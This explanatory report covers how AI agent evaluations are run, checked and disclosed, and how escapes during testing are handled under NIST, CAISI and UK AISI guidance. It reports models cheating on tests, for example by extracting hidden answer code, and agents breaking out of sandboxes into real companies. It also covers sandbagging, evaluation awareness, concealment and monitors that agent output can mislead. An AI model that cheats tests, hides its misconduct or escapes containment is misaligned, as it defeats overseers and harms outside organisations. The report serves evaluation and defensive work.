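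The last recommendation is that benchmark developers specify what an agent may do. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the other evaluators had posted. Scores from the two set-ups weren't comparable, and the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preference for either.

### A shared method for analysing transcripts

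The paper by Dubois and colleagues is the clearest case of evaluators agreeing on a method. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* confirms that the centre contributed several lessons from its cheating review. UK AISI had the larger part, with 12 of the 20 authors, while CAISI and METR had one each. The paper illustrates its seven steps with an investigation of tests like the Cybench one above:

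1. Define the purpose. The researchers wanted to know whether anything had made the scores inaccurate or invalid.
2. Prepare a database of logs. They removed incomplete runs and kept 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Explore the logs. Scores were unexpectedly low, and a sample of transcripts showed agents declining steps as "too dangerous" or giving up halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found some of these cases but missed others.
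4. Refine the question. "Can I trust this test?" became a question about refusals, with definite signs to look for.
5. Develop a *scanner*, which is any automated method for finding a pattern in logs. Here it was a language model that sorted transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to a persistent one. Early versions sometimes carried on with the hacking task instead of grading it, so the researchers rewrote the scanner's instructions.
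6. Validate the scanner by comparing its labels with human ones.
7. Use the results, for example by running the refused tasks again or testing whether refusals predict failure.

The example concerns refusals, which make a model look less capable than it is, whereas cheating makes it look more capable. Reading the logs can also reveal missing tools or unclear instructions. This only works if the logs are complete, and *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) names missing context as the most common obstacle.

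Validation needs a better measure than accuracy. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, a scanner that never flagged anything would be 99.7% accurate. Dubois and colleagues use the F1 score, which ignores the cases that a scanner correctly leaves alone:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of missed cases. A perfect scanner scores 1. The scanner that flags nothing scores 0, and the one with 30 correct flags and 100 false alarms scores about 0.38.

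The refusal scanner scored 0.998 on whether a refusal had occurred and chose the right category 99% of the time. A scanner for cheating would probably do worse. Dubois and colleagues consider refusals relatively objective, so they had a single researcher label them, and they suggest that scanners find explicit signs of cheating more easily than subtle ones. It is also unclear which model produced the score, because the paper names GPT-5 as the scanner in one sentence and reports the score of Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. After seeing the validation results, the researchers widened the definition of an indirect refusal and tested the new version on the same validation set. As with prompts, tuning and testing on the same items inflates the result, and a fresh set of labels would have avoided this.

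### How often models try to cheat

UK AISI defines cheating as taking an action that is outside the task's scope, or that the rules forbid, to reach a goal by an unintended shortcut. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked attempted this in its cyber tests, although nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

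| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates are much higher than CAISI's because UK AISI counted attempts, whether or not they worked. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 475 runs, so the 95% margin of error is about 3 points either way if the runs were independent. With a similar number of runs for each model, the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is probably real, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Sol could easily be due to chance.

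UK AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods matter more. Earlier research that CAISI cites had pointed the other way. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic built impossible versions of common benchmarks, which a model could pass only by cheating, and more capable models generally cheated more. The two findings are compatible, since an impossible task gives a model that keeps trying nothing to do except cheat. In one misconfigured UK AISI task that was also impossible, a model even tried to reach the test infrastructure from an outside service. (For incidents of this kind there is now separate voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026).)

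UK AISI couldn't reliably expose cheating by asking the models about their conduct. The models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. They often didn't mention the cheating in their visible reasoning either. Some considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway. UK AISI therefore uses both an automated monitor and human reviewers. It says it manually reviews the transcripts behind all its published capability results, and that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

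Anthropic's check for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 also relied partly on the model's visible reasoning. UK AISI's results support Zvi Mowshowitz's doubts about that check, although cheating and sandbagging are different behaviours and Opus 4.7 often produced no reasoning for the action in question.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

Cheating became a much bigger problem when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass.

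METR normally counts such runs as failures. It also calculated Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

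The way evaluators treat cheating can make a large difference to a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in four, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so this length is beyond the model's horizon if cheating counts as failure, but within it under the other two treatments.

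Each of the treatments can bias the result. Counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success gives the model credit for an ability it hasn't shown. Leaving the run out is fair only if cheating is unrelated to how hard the model finds the task. If a model mostly cheats when it is stuck, leaving those runs out removes what would otherwise have been failures. For Sol, leaving runs out also removed all the data on several informative long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

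The choice also affects rankings. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 71 hours, Sol would be well ahead of both. METR did not have this problem with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It gave that model a single estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

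METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends more on OpenAI's evidence than it would have if METR's own test had worked.

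METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In UK AISI's cyber tests, however, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat slightly more often than Sol. METR suspects that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect the rate, so a rate from one set of tests may not hold for another.

### What CAISI's guidance would have METR report

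CAISI's advice depends on how common the cheating is. If it is rare, evaluators may find and discard the affected runs. If it affects many tasks, CAISI suggests adding a check to the scoring that automatically marks those runs as failures. Cheating was common enough on Sol's long tasks to leave some of them without usable data, so CAISI's advice supports using METR's standard method, which gives a figure of 11.3 hours.

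When cheating is rare, how an evaluator handles it barely changes the score. If 3 of 600 successes in 1,000 runs are due to cheating, the score is 59.7% when the evaluator counts them as failures and 59.9% when it discards them. But CAISI gives no threshold for "rare", and the overall rate of cheating can be misleading. On CVE-Bench, the cheating was concentrated in a few of the 15 tasks, so discarding those runs could leave little data on the tasks with loopholes.

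The draft guidance also supports publishing the other two numbers. According to the *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, the draft discusses sensitivity analyses, which show how much a result depends on the evaluator's choices. Practice 3.1 also cautions that a statistical analysis may not account for every source of systematic variation. METR's three estimates amount to a sensitivity analysis, and its statement that none of them is robust is a qualified claim of the sort practice 3.3 calls for.

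METR describes its review in less detail than CAISI advises. Its post doesn't give Sol's cheating rate, the number of runs affected or the method of detection, so readers can't judge how much cheating METR may have missed. Any successful cheating it missed would make even the 11.3-hour estimate too high.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

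Evaluators can give a test away by accident. Dubois and colleagues describe AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". The researchers discovered this only later. They offer a scanner that looks for signs of evaluation awareness, quotes the suspicious details and notes whether the model mentioned the test only in its private reasoning. They also recommend comparing the rate of evaluation awareness in tests with the rate in real use, since a model may sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. It is still unclear how best to detect evaluation awareness.

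CAISI's advice to state rules clearly may make it easier for agents to recognise that they are being tested. Its old CVE-Bench instructions told the agent it would "fail the interview" if it looked up public exploits. The new ones say an attempt "will be judged a failure" if the agent crashes the server by the wrong means, and few real assignments include such a warning. Clear rules are probably still worthwhile when the aim is to measure skill, but an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent would stay within its limits unprompted may prefer to leave the warning out.

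Evaluation awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems. It warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because the models might have learned to evade detection. That warning applies to GPT-6 Astra, which by OpenAI's figures misbehaves much less than Sol, though Astra may really be better behaved. To rule out concealment, outsiders would need what METR calls deep access to a developer's internal systems, which conventional pre-release tests don't provide. OpenAI's figures also don't establish how many of Astra's benchmark successes involved cheating, because a model may behave differently on different sets of tasks.

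### Accuracy and reliability

Even an agent that never cheats may be too inconsistent to use. The Princeton researchers' complaint that CAISI's draft neglects reliability rests on their study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). It uses twelve measures in four groups, and the draft already has something to offer on three of them:

| Group | What it covers | What the draft already contains | What the researchers would add |
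|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent does the same thing each time | Number of trials as a setting; results for each item | Repeated runs as a requirement |
| Robustness | Whether small changes or faults upset it | A definition; sensitivity analyses | Deliberate changes to wording, data formats and infrastructure |
| Predictability | Whether it knows when it is likely to fail | Nothing on the agent's own confidence | Comparing its stated confidence with its results |
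| Safety | How bad its failures are | Worst-case behaviour, as an emerging practice | Reporting how severe the failures are |

The researchers found that agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service timing out, but could fail when a request was reworded. Most agents also couldn't predict which tasks they would get wrong, so their owners can't rely on them to ask for help.

Consistency matters even when two agents have the same accuracy. Suppose that one agent always succeeds at 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while another has a 70% chance of success at every task on every attempt. Over five attempts at each task, they compare as follows:

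| | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks completed all five times | 70% | 17% |
| Tasks completed at least once | 70% | 99.8% |

One attempt per task can't distinguish these agents. An evaluator who wants a precise estimate of generalized accuracy might sensibly spend 1,000 runs on 1,000 different items, but those runs wouldn't show whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. The Princeton researchers are right that the draft needs to make repetition a goal in itself, at least for evaluators who want to know whether an agent is dependable.

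Repeating runs doesn't correct for errors in the answer key. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the researchers found grading errors that made agents look overconfident, because the benchmark penalised them for correct answers. When they removed the faulty tasks, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. The researchers want CAISI to warn under practice 2.4, on debugging, that such errors can distort measures of reliability more than accuracy.

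How much reliability matters depends on the purpose of the test. A hacker who can keep trying would prefer the agent that fails at random, because it completes almost every task within five attempts. UK AISI therefore needs a consistency score less than a business choosing an agent to deal with its customers does.

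## How do evaluators keep a tested agent inside its test?

An agent with internet access can look up the answers to its test or interfere with computers unrelated to the test. When CAISI drafted NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026, it was mainly concerned with agents looking up answers. According to Smith, CAISI considers the choice of whether to allow internet access particularly consequential because access can contaminate a benchmark. By October, agents had broken into real companies during tests, and CAISI had joined two security agencies in publishing advice on the risk to outside computers.

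### Internet access and the validity of a test

Writing new questions doesn't fully protect a test from an agent that can search the web. NIST points out that an agent may find the solution online even when the benchmark is newer than the model, for instance if the benchmark uses past bugs whose fixes are public.

Cutting off the internet also blocks legitimate uses. In CAISI's own tests, agents most often used the internet to install software packages. Some also consulted FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers, during codebreaking challenges, which CAISI considers legitimate. NIST therefore weighs legitimate uses against unwanted ones, and the balance differs from task to task. Evaluators can block all access, as CAISI does in coding tests, or have the network allow only the sites on an approved list (an *allowlist*), as it does in cyber tests. UK AISI's Inspect software has settings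 for controlling internet access.

An allowlist that prevents cheating may still fail to contain an agent. To contain it, the evaluator must consider what the agent could send to each site, as well as what it could read there that would help it cheat. A code-sharing site might contain no answers to the test and still let an agent publish a program that strangers would run.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

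In the best-known incident, between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for advanced hacking skills escaped a restricted environment and broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. According to The Space Lab's *Trump’s White House Is Testing OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google* (2026), the agents were trying to complete a benchmark and used several security flaws, one of them previously unknown. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

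Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. It disclosed them on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April. The models had been doing capture-the-flag exercises. A misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

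OpenAI's agents got through an existing barrier, so OpenAI needed a stronger one. Anthropic, by contrast, had no barrier but believed it did, and checking the connection before the test could have revealed the mistake. The false instruction made matters worse, because a model that believes everything it encounters is part of a simulation has little reason to hold back.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. At the average rate, an evaluator who did 10,000 similar runs would have about a 19% chance of at least one breach, if the runs were independent. But the average probably understates the risk for runs with a live internet connection, because many of the 141,000 runs may have had no route to the internet. Runs also aren't always independent. In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents took part in the same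 breach.

Google and Meta have disclosed incidents too. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, the four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October. By his own count, there were probably more than 80. He says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Google's Gemini breached three companies in May, and other agents reached Australia's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. He has a commercial interest in stressing the danger, and his higher total depends on what he counted as an incident.

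### What counts as a control incident

On 16 October, CAISI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary key practices for handling such incidents. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The Vanguard USA reports that CISA particularly has in mind unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. Evaluators who give a chatbot a multiple-choice test need the practices much less.

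The agencies define an "SI control incident" (SI is the administration's term for AI) as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers measures, explicit or implicit, that limit the task or keep humans in charge. A *near-miss* is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

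This fills a gap in earlier guidance. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing federal definitions didn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. A conventional cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. For example, an agent with permission to use a company's bank account could make an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything.

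"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies. Anthropic's cases are less obvious because the company had told its models to hack something, though not real organisations. They probably qualify too, since the operator's limits can be implicit, and the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness caused by human error.

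The definition excludes an agent that attacks a company because someone hid malicious instructions in a web page. The TechRadar author calls this a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for counting how often agents exceed their instructions unprompted, but the damage to the company may be the same, and the operator still has to stop the agent.

### The ten key practices

The practices follow an incident through five stages, which the National Law Review describes in detail:

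| Stage | Key practices | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; use disposable machines; send network traffic through an allowlist and a monitored gateway |
| | 2. Organisational readiness | Assess risks before starting; hold drills; use external auditors; start only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Define each agent's limits; watch the model, its scaffold, the computer and the network |
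| | 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Attack the monitors to find weaknesses; keep logs out of agents' reach |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve model weights, logs and reasoning; have humans verify key facts |
| | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected runs automatically; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verified containment | Rebuild from clean copies; test every control before restarting; record the remaining risk |
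| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited |
| | 9. Government | Make the reports the law requires, then share more voluntarily |
| | 10. The public | Publish details where appropriate |

A hypothetical incident shows how the stages fit together. An evaluator plants a fake password, called a *canary*, in a part of the network the agent has no reason to visit. The agent finds the password and tries to use it, which sets off an alarm. Software stops the run and pauses other copies of the agent, while staff save the logs, cancel any real passwords the agent obtained and rebuild the machine. Before restarting, they replay the agent's actions to check that the improved controls catch them.

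The agencies expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so they recommend several layers of control. They also advise evaluators not to trust monitors too much. A monitor is often a language model that reads the agent's output, which could contain instructions that mislead it. The output can mislead a monitor even without an attack, as when Dubois and colleagues' early scanner carried on hacking instead of grading. The agencies therefore recommend using a model from a different family to cross-check the facts of an incident.

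Automatic shutdown is important because agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react. Participants in a NIST workshop warned of this, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

If an agent earns a high score by escaping during training, further training on that run could reinforce the behaviour. Penalising only the escapes that monitors catch might teach the model to avoid detection. After an incident during training, the agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which means choosing a recovery procedure that avoids both effects.

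### Who reports to whom

The reporting advice covers four kinds of recipient:

| Recipient | What the organisation should share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of compromised or exploited systems, even if they weren't the final target | Notice of the incident, with timelines and transcripts for their own responders | Recommended |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cybersecurity incidents | Legal duty, where one applies |
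| CAISI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near-misses, with an explanation of the unsanctioned actions | Voluntary |
| The public | Details of the incident, as early as feasible | Recommended where appropriate |

The agencies also want lessons shared with others involved in a test, such as the model's developer and the company that supplied the computers. This would be useful in a case like Anthropic's, where the two parties understood the test's setup differently.

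Voluntary reports to CAISI could reveal patterns that no single evaluator would see, especially in near-misses, since these have no victims who would complain. But a developer has commercial reasons not to report a near-miss that no outsider has noticed.

Victims can also lose evidence when a developer is slow to tell them about a breach, because many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. According to the TechRadar article, OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm Gemini's breaches in May. Under a 90-day policy, Australia would have had six days left to save the earliest records, and the companies that Gemini breached would already have lost theirs. A phrase such as "as early as feasible" gives a developer a lot of discretion over timing, and a fixed number of days would be much more useful to victims.

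### What was already in use

Much of the advice comes from existing cybersecurity practice. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies drew on NIST's general guide to incident response and on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models securely. A Russian news report, *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026), concluded that they had gathered existing practices into one checklist without proposing fundamentally new methods. That is largely fair, as evaluators had already taken several of the recommended steps:

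| Measure | Use before October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Allowlists | CAISI in its cyber tests; available to users of UK AISI's Inspect |
| Automated review of transcripts, with human checks | CAISI and UK AISI, mainly to find cheating |
| Searching other runs for similar failures | Anthropic, in its review of 141,000 runs |
| Outside investigation | METR, after the Hugging Face breach |
| Pausing work after an incident | OpenAI and Anthropic |

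Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI's pause didn't prevent another escape. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. A pause only helps if the developer uses it to find and repair weaknesses. Practice 7 is more demanding because the operator has to show that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before agents resume.

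The definition of a control incident is new, as is the invitation to report near-misses to CAISI and the NSA. Training-safe recovery also goes beyond ordinary cybersecurity, because retraining an agent could teach it to hide its faults, a risk that doesn't arise when reinstalling a normal program. Some developers may already have done this privately, but evaluators now have public advice to follow.

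NIST intends to update its general incident-response guide and is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions by AI systems. The TechRadar author wants more guidance for companies that use agents or are harmed by them. He notes that the practices don't tell operators to monitor the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Records of their use can be valuable because the system that receives a request keeps its own log, which the agent may be unable to alter.

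### The cost of strict isolation

Isolation makes a test less like real use. CAISI acknowledges that full internet access may be necessary for some tasks, or the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. The International Network advises evaluators to reproduce the conditions of real use as far as is practical. For example, an isolated agent might fail to attack a simulated company only because it couldn't read a software manual. A criminal's agent could download it, so the test would underestimate the danger.

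Evaluators can recover some of the realism by putting copies of software packages and manuals inside the sandbox, where the agent can use them without sending anything out. These copies take work to maintain and can't reproduce a live service that changes in response to the agent's actions. The agent may also infer that it is in a test if the internet it sees is obviously artificial.

An evaluator could also test the skills separately, with hacking in a closed network and web research on live sites using harmless tasks. The results wouldn't show how well an agent combines the two, but no agent would have both a hacking assignment and access to real targets.

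Strict isolation also requires disposable machines, constant monitoring and outside audits, which small third-party evaluators may not be able to afford. The agencies reduce the expense somewhat by allowing one risk assessment to cover several runs. If only large developers and governments can afford to test dangerous agents, there will be fewer independent checks on their results. Shared facilities with suitable controls would help smaller evaluators run these tests.

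Despite these drawbacks, there is a strong case for strict isolation in hacking tests of unreleased models with reduced safeguards, because the evaluator benefits from a more realistic test while an escape would mostly harm people who never agreed to take part. The case is weaker for an agent that compares hotel prices, since it needs live websites to do its job and the evaluator can withhold payment details and limit which sites it may visit.

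## What do evaluators publish, and can an outsider check it?

Few people who read an evaluation report could repeat the tests. They may not have the questions or the money, and before release they don't have the model. They have to judge the result from what the evaluator publishes, and the last two practices in NIST AI 800-2 cover what that should be.

### Practices 3.2 and 3.3

Practice 3.2 recommends that evaluators share details of the protocol and the data behind the score, ideally with results for each item and, as an emerging practice, transcripts.

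Item-level results can change what a reader should conclude. Suppose that model A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 87. Their separate 95% intervals, about 71% to 87% and 79% to 92%, overlap. Now suppose that B answered every question that A did, plus seven more. If the models were equally good, each question that only one of them answered would be as likely to favour A as B, so the chance that all seven would favour the same model is

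$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^7 \approx 0.016.$$

B is probably better. But the totals would be the same if B answered 12 questions that A missed and A answered 5 that B missed. A split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 14% of the time, so it is weak evidence of a difference. A reader who has only the totals can't tell which of these happened.

Transcripts can show what kinds of mistakes an agent made. The Princeton researchers had a language model check agents' transcripts from the customer-service test τ-bench against a set of rules. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* reports that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores would not have shown. The researchers want CAISI to treat the release of transcripts as a prerequisite for evaluating an agent's safety. Releasing them would be unwise for some tests, because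 a transcript contains the question and may contain a working attack.

Under Practice 3.3, evaluators should limit their claims to what the test supports. The Princeton researchers would also qualify those claims by how the agent is used, because an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough when a person checks its work but inadequate when it acts alone.

### What METR, UK AISI and the developers disclose

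An organisation may disclose a great deal about one test and very little about another, so the table uses particular results as examples.

| What a reader needs | METR | UK AISI | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Names GPT-5.6 Sol | Names the five models in its cheating study | Anthropic distinguishes Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| Settings | Publishes general guidelines on elicitation | Gives token budgets and the number of answers allowed in its work on inference scaling | Anthropic and OpenAI give the reasoning effort for at least some results |
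| Number of trials | Doesn't say how many of Sol's runs involved cheating | Five attempts per task under each condition in the same work | OpenAI gives the number of cases when introducing one of five Astra results |
| Intervals | 95% intervals for two of Sol's three time horizons | 95% intervals in its HiBayES demonstrations | OpenAI: 95% intervals for one of the five Astra results. Anthropic: error bars of an unspecified kind. Google DeepMind: a standard error for a mathematics system |
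| Item-level results | One time horizon for all tasks combined | Success rates on sets of private tasks | OpenAI splits Astra's MedChemBench score by skill |
| Transcripts | Describes examples of Sol's cheating | Says it manually reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results | Anthropic had a model search 1,000 transcripts for sandbagging |
| Limits of the claim | Calls none of Sol's three time horizons robust | Says that, to the best of its knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated its results | OpenAI says MedChemBench doesn't establish whether a model can discover a drug |

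In these examples, the evaluators are clearest about which model they tested and what the result doesn't establish. They are weakest on item-level results and transcripts, giving readers only a summary or an assurance that somebody has looked at them. Careful private review makes a score more accurate, but outsiders still have to trust the reviewer.

CAISI has itself benefited from other evaluators' openness, since only their posted transcripts revealed that they ran SWE-bench Verified offline.

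Sometimes an evaluator publishes detailed findings but doesn't name the models. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that each developer's newest models solved 55% of a set of hacking tasks at least once in ten attempts, but identifies the models only by number. Other evaluators can learn from the method, but they can't compare the 55% with their own results for the same models.

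### The Evaluation Cards study

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how much of this information is public. They first drew up a list of what should accompany a published result. They narrowed 748 papers from a literature search to 52 and extracted 730 recommendations from those. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10 interviews according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text). The working version of the list has 28 fields, such as the benchmark's purpose, the scoring rule and the run settings.

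The researchers then filled in the fields automatically from three kinds of source: a community archive of evaluation results, machine-generated descriptions of benchmarks, and catalogues of models. They had to standardise the names, because one model might appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another. They also recorded which part of a benchmark and which scoring rule each score belonged to, since two scores on "MATH" may cover different sets of problems. The resulting collection covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. The researchers found three large gaps:

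- Settings: 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. All the combinations for agent benchmarks lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent.
- Documentation: the median benchmark had 10.7% of the information on the list, equivalent to 3 of the 28 fields.
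- Independent results: for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score.

For 180 pairs that both a developer and a third party had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

Developers are probably less secretive than that zero suggests. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and software that converts results into a common format, so it may lack settings that a developer mentions in a footnote. Anthropic and OpenAI do publish some of their settings. The study is better evidence of what a reader can find in one place than of everything developers have disclosed. That is still relevant to a buyer comparing ten models, who may well have time to check only one source.

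When more than one organisation reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Some of these differences are due to chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. If two organisations each ran the 200-item test from the earlier statistical example once with identical settings, their scores would differ by more than 5 points over a fifth of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain differences this large in half of the cases, but organisations usually don't report the settings that might explain the rest.

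Reuel and colleagues doubt that another form would help, because evaluators have not widely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Several already exist. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developed after consultation with 23 experts. In July 2026, NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) as a starting draft for a formal standard. CAISI also has a template for evaluation reports. Automatic collection reduces the work, but it can only collect what evaluators have put in a machine-readable format.

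### What evaluators can reasonably keep secret

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute addresses disclosure and secrecy together in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is Canada's innovation ministry). It starts from a presumption of openness. At a minimum, evaluators should state:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent;
- what they measured and how, including whether people checked any automated scoring;
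- the exact model or system and its settings;
- the uncertainty and the limits on how far the results generalise;
- any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer.

ISED considers these principles consistent with NIST AI 800-2 but applies them to every type of evaluation, while CAISI's draft covers only automated benchmarks. ISED also expects more disclosure when a system could do more harm.

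Evaluators may withhold questions and answers that would help someone build a weapon or attack a network, methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and enough of the test set to prevent contamination. How much of the test set to hold back is unsettled. A small private portion gives the evaluator an uncontaminated score to compare with the score on the public portion. But developers can generate new training data that resembles the published questions, so ISED thinks evaluators must withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially.

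The Canadian institute also recommends different levels of detail for different readers. For a test of whether a model helps novices make a nerve agent, the public could learn how experts wrote and checked the questions, see a few invented examples, and get the score with its interval. Vetted government bodies could see the real questions. The developer could see the dangerous answers, because it has to fix them. Under this arrangement, keeping the questions secret doesn't justify withholding the number of trials.

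### CAISI's unpublished evaluations

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but published few of them, including its assessments of Chinese models. Its practice therefore looks very different from its advice to others, partly because of the work it does.

CAISI gets access to American companies' unreleased models through voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first of these in August 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Developers have also given it versions of their models with safeguards removed.

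There are good reasons to keep parts of these tests confidential. A detailed account of how an unprotected model broke into a network could teach others to do the same. The developer may not have announced the model yet, and it will want time to fix the weaknesses CAISI finds. CAISI also depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. If they expected every bad result to be published, some might stop sharing their most capable models, and the government would know less about those models.

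None of these reasons justifies withholding all the information recommended in practice 3.2. Once a model is on sale, CAISI could publish the date of its test, the model version, the benchmarks, the number of trials and whether the safeguards were on, and still keep the questions and transcripts private. Without even a list of completed evaluations, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical of the 40. CAISI may have followed all nine practices internally, but outsiders can't check that for the unpublished tests.

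### Independence and access

When an evaluator can't publish the evidence, readers need to know whether it was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, has begun to set terms for this in its standard AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations". Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes the network's launch, which had speakers from METR, RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates the standard's first version to December 2025 and lists Conrad Stosz, a former acting director of CAISI, as its first author.

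A common standard could strengthen evaluators' position in negotiations with developers. If a small nonprofit asks for better access on its own, the developer can easily turn it down and choose a less demanding competitor, which is harder to do if the competitor insists on the same minimum.

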